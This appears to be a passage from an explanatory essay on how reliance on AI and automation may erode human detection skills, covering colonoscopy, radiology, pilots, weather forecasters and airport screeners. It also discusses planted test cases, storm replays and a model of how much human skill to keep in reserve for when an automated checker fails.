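### Three years without a decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found the opposite at a Japanese centre, where detection without AI did not decline. The centre installed AI in half its examination rooms and tracked detection from 2021 to 2023. The researchers compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without, matched so that the patients were similar. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent sustained a higher rate in unaided examinations, while the others showed no significant change.

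If lack of practice had caused the Polish decline, three years of AI use should have caused a larger decline than three months. The Japanese result therefore makes a general loss of ability less likely, at least where people still do much of their work unaided. But the study covered a single centre and excluded examinations by novices. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, adds that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI.

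*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter published in February 2026, drew a less comforting conclusion from the same data. It points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas and cancers in the group without AI, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than double that in the AI group. The letter suggests that the AI distracted doctors by drawing their attention to tiny growths.

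If distraction explained the whole difference between the matched groups of patients, doctors using the AI would have had to miss more than half of the cancers. That seems a lot, so sicker patients may have ended up in the rooms without AI despite the matching. Even if the letter is right, it describes a loss of attention while the AI's marks are on the screen, so it doesn't contradict the finding that unaided detection did not decline.

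Direct evidence of deskilling among radiologists and forecasters is hard to find. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for studies of clinicians' performance after exposure to AI and found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The radiologists who rejected fewer of an AI's blood-clot detections in its second year may have been checking less carefully, but nobody tested them without the AI. Forecasters have long records of their scores, but those scores reflect the machine's help as well as their own skill.

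Airline pilots have had longer than forecasters to lose their skills to automation. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews simulator evidence that pilots who rely on automation retain their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. Research on other unused skills also finds that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. This is a concern for forecasting, where nearly all the skill is cognitive.

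In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. Pilots who enjoy flying by hand may both practise more and fly better, so the study doesn't prove that practice improved their performance. The result is still a reason to ask when a forecaster last analysed a dangerous storm unaided, as well as how many years they have worked.

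### Scheduled practice

Some regulators require regular practice. A licensed US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, and anyone who falls short must do 40 hours under supervision before returning. A US airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

These rules ensure that people practise, but a count of shifts doesn't show whether they have kept their skills, and sometimes there is no count. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency had limited means of knowing how often they did.

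A forecast office could hide its algorithm's output during some shifts so that forecasters practise working without it. Doing this on quiet days would risk little but give them little practice with difficult storms. They would get better practice on dangerous days, but could miss tornadoes that the alert would have helped them catch. PRAIM's design avoids this trade-off because its radiologists read every case before they could see a safety-net alert.

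The doctors in the Polish study did nearly half of their later examinations without the AI, and their detection rate still fell, so working unaided may not be enough to keep people able to reanalyse. If the cause was reduced attention, the doctors needed a reason to look harder as well as time without the AI.

Snellman's scoring programme gave forecasters weekly results showing whether their own judgement was improving on the machine's. Bad departures from the guidance lowered the score, so forecasters gained nothing by disagreeing for its own sake. In a related comparison at 16 airports, forecasters correctly predicted 28 percent of cloud ceilings below 1,000 feet, compared with 11 percent for the automated MOS guidance. But the agency's official score rated the two about equal, because it gave too little weight to the rare low clouds that matter most to pilots. An office that scores its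 forecasters against a tornado algorithm should therefore score the dangerous storms separately.

### Replaying old storms

Replays of past storms can give forecasters the difficult cases that ordinary shifts lack. The office plays back archived radar data at normal speed, and the forecaster, who doesn't know what happened next, decides whether to issue a warning. In an afternoon, a forecaster can work through more tornadic storms than many offices see in a year.

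The best evidence for this kind of training comes from other fields. Reactor operators practise specified emergencies every year, on a simulator where necessary. In medicine, Gan and Gan cite a meta-analysis in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. The testbed experiments with archived storms show that replays are practical for forecasters. But those experiments tested radars and software, so they don't show whether replays preserve forecasters' skill. To find out, an office would have to test forecasters on new storms some months after the replays.

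Which storms forecasters replay matters as much as how many. A forecaster who practises only on famous supercells will mainly get better at recognising storms like them, so replays should also include storms that people tend to misjudge, storms for which the algorithm issued no alert, and harmless storms that looked dangerous. Some replays should run several storms at once, because a forecaster who can analyse one storm well may still fail when another is waiting.

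### Fictional weapons in real luggage

People know that a replay is a test, so it measures what they can do when they are paying attention. An organisation can measure what they do in ordinary work by planting cases with known answers among the real ones.

Airport security has the most developed version, threat image projection. As a screener examines passengers' bags, software occasionally adds the X-ray image of a fictional gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. If the screener presses a button to report the threat, the software reveals that the item was fictional, and the screener can check the real bag without it. If the screener lets the bag through, a message shows that they missed a test item.

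Over many bags, the airport learns how often each screener finds the planted items during real shifts, including when they are tired or the queue is long, and whether that rate falls over time. Screeners get immediate feedback, which they almost never get from real bombs because these are so rare. The planted items may also help keep screeners alert, since any bag might contain one. The score therefore measures how well screeners do when they know tests are running, and they might do worse if the tests stopped.

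Planted images only test whether a screener can detect the kinds of threat in the software's library. A screener may have learned to recognise those images, or may notice that an item looks pasted in, and still miss an unfamiliar bomb. The score also leaves out false alarms. Someone who stopped every bag would find every planted weapon, so the airport needs to know how often each screener stops harmless bags. A low score alone doesn't show whether the screener lacks ability or attention. Giving the same person similar images in an announced test would help to show which.

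Breast-screening programmes could use planted cases in much the same way, by adding old mammograms with known cancers to a radiologist's worklist. The software would have to keep the planted cases out of patients' records and reveal the test before anyone recalled a woman. It would also need to suppress the safety-net alert for those cases, or the score would measure the radiologist and the AI together.

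Planting a fictional tornado in live radar data would be reckless, because a forecaster might warn the public about it or miss a real storm while examining it. Weather offices should plant cases only in replays. To measure attention on real shifts, they should check workstation records for how often forecasters open the velocity data for storms without an alert.

### How many planted cases are enough

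Suppose a radiologist used to find 90 percent of planted cancers and the clinic wants to know whether the rate has fallen to 80 percent. A test with 20 cases is too small to tell. A radiologist who still finds 90 percent will get 16 or fewer right about 13 percent of the time by chance. One who now finds 80 percent will get 18 or more right about 21 percent of the time.

If the clinic plants *n* cases in an earlier period and *n* in a later one, the standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two scores varies by chance, is:

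standard error = √(0.9 × 0.1/*n* + 0.8 × 0.2/*n*) = 0.5/√*n*

The measured fall must be at least 1.96 standard errors for the clinic to call it statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

| Planted cases in each period | Standard error | Smallest significant fall | Chance of detecting a true fall from 90% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 13.9 points | about 30% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 9.8 points | about 50% |
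| 200 | 3.5 points | 6.9 points | about 80% |

The clinic therefore needs about 200 cases in each period, or 400 in all, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the decline. If it already knew the 90 percent rate precisely from long experience, it would need about 86 new cases.

An airport screener who sees six planted items a shift will reach 200 in 34 shifts, but a radiologist who gets one planted case a week will need nearly four years and may have lost the earlier skill by then. Ten radiologists with one case each a week would reach a combined 200 in 20 weeks, but their combined score would show only whether the group had declined. If one of the ten fell from 90 to 80 percent, the group's average would drop by only one point.

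The clinic should draw both sets of cases at random from the same pool. If the later cases are harder, the radiologist's skill will seem to have declined. Repeating the earlier cases avoids that problem, but the radiologist may remember them. The clinic also needs enough healthy cases to notice if a radiologist is keeping up the detection rate by flagging more cases overall.

### How much skill to keep in reserve

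Practice and tests take time, and a good algorithm makes them seem less necessary. Gan and Gan modelled this problem mathematically. In their model, an organisation relies on people and an automated checker to find errors, and the checker sometimes fails. People lose part of their skill in each period unless practice or training replaces it. The organisation chooses how much to spend on maintaining skill to minimise the total cost of practice, training and undetected errors.

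A better checker leaves fewer errors for a skilled person to catch while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice. The table shows the result after the checker has worked for a long time without failing. The figures are simulated, with people assumed to flag 5 percent of the cases that contain no error.

| Quality of the checker | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
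|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the model, the organisation foresees the loss of skill and accepts it, because the best checker reduces the overall share of errors missed from 15.0 to 8.8 percent. During failures, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3 percent of errors, compared with 23.0 percent for the one with the worst. Good average performance therefore doesn't ensure acceptable performance when the machine is down.

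An organisation that cares about the second aim can set a minimum share of errors that people must be able to find whenever the checker fails. In the model, a minimum of half adds nothing to total costs with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation already keeps enough skill. With the best checker, it raises total costs by about 15 percent. The organisation can also accept more false alarms during a failure. If people flag 20 percent of error-free cases instead of 5 percent, the share of errors they find at the start of the failure rises from 21.5 to 50.6 percent with no extra training. For a forecast office, that would mean more unnecessary warnings.

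An office that plans to retrain people after the checker fails still needs a reserve of skill to last until the training takes effect. Suppose the office needs one unit of skill, loses 10 percent of what it has each month, and gets no benefit from new training until four months after a failure begins. If it starts with exactly one unit, it will have 0.90 after one month, 0.81 after two and 0.73 after three. To have one unit left after three months, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37 units. Training already under way can reduce that requirement if it takes effect in time.

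The model covers lost ability but not lost attention. It also assumes that people know when the checker has failed. A forecaster gets no notice when an algorithm fails to flag a dangerous storm, so an office has to keep testing the algorithm on recent cases as well as testing its staff.

The model's central assumption, that a better machine makes human skill less valuable, only partly holds for an alert used as a safety net. A better alert makes a forecaster's first look less valuable because it catches more of what the forecaster misses. But it also calls the forecaster back to more storms that really are dangerous, and the forecaster has to recognise the danger on the second look. Both looks depend on the same skill at reading storms, so an office with a good alert has more reason to pay for practice than the model suggests.
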